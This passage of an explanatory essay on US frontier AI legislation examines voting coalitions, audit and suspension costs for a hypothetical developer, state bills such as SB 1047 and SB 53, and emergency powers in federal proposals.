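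This deadlock can end if the groups come to value the provisions differently, even if neither group gains votes. Suppose a narrower preemption clause takes away only 1 point for B but still adds 3 for O. A bill combining that clause with reporting and audits is then worth +1 to both groups, and it passes. If a serious accident changed the value O places on reporting and audits from −2 to +1, those duties could pass by themselves.

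The second version resembles the Congress that meets in January 2027, with a Democratic majority and a president who can veto its bills. But the groups in the example don't match the parties, since Democrats and Republicans both sponsored the FRONTIER Act and some Republicans want stronger rules than some Democrats. Members of a real group also disagree with each other, and nobody can measure their preferences in points.

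Real legislatures also have more places where a bill can fail. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, the two chambers can pass different versions, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In the first version of the example, a bill with reporting, audits and preemption would get exactly 60 votes, so one defection would stop it.

### Whether agreement on disclosure leads to agreement on release

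Disclosure gives officials information they need to write stricter rules. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A regulator that receives many such reports can learn which warning signs came before an accident and base a release rule on them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would similarly use several months of testing to design a permanent system.

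Shared duties may also build trust. If auditors handled Alder's secrets carefully for two years and their criticism was usually sound, Alder might worry less about letting similar people advise on a suspension. Officials would gain experience and might learn that some dangers they feared were unlikely.

But a power to block releases could make companies less candid in what they disclose. A bad pathogen test result that Alder only has to publish is embarrassing, but one that can also stop the release gives Alder a reason to choose an easier test or avoid running a difficult one. Outside testers would limit this problem because Alder would no longer control the test.

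The larger obstacle is cost. Suppose an audit costs Alder $2 million a year and a new model would bring in $20 million a month. A three-month suspension would cost $60 million, thirty times as much as the audit. If officials suspended one release in twenty, the average cost would be $3 million per release, much closer to the price of an audit. Alder might still fear a suspension more than that average suggests, because customers who left during it might not come back.

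Two groups can agree completely about the facts in Alder's report and still disagree about whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or suspend a harmless one. If officials have no power to block a release and Alder's model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have been Alder's customers. Suspending a harmless model mainly hurts Alder and the people who wanted to use it.

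State laws so far give little support to the idea that agreement on disclosure leads to agreement on release rules. SB 1047 would have barred California developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state later passed SB 53 without such a bar. New York also dropped its bar on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, while keeping its disclosure duties. In both states, removing the release rule seems to have made agreement on disclosure easier. Groups that accepted disclosure on those terms had not agreed to move towards release rules, and some may have wanted to avoid them.

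Federal proposals have since become stricter, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft include emergency powers. The incidents of summer 2026 probably contributed more to this than experience with disclosure did, since SB 53 had been in force for only about seven months when sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. But the inclusion of emergency powers in both texts suggests that they are easier to agree on than a licence for every model.

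Both coalitions would let the government act against an imminent catastrophe. They disagree about whether the Commerce Secretary can act alone or must persuade a judge, and they could also disagree about what counts as "imminent". Alder's pathogen test shows what the model could help someone do, but not that anyone is about to do it. A judge might therefore refuse to block the release, while groups that want binding standards would see the same result as the reason the government needs the power to block it.
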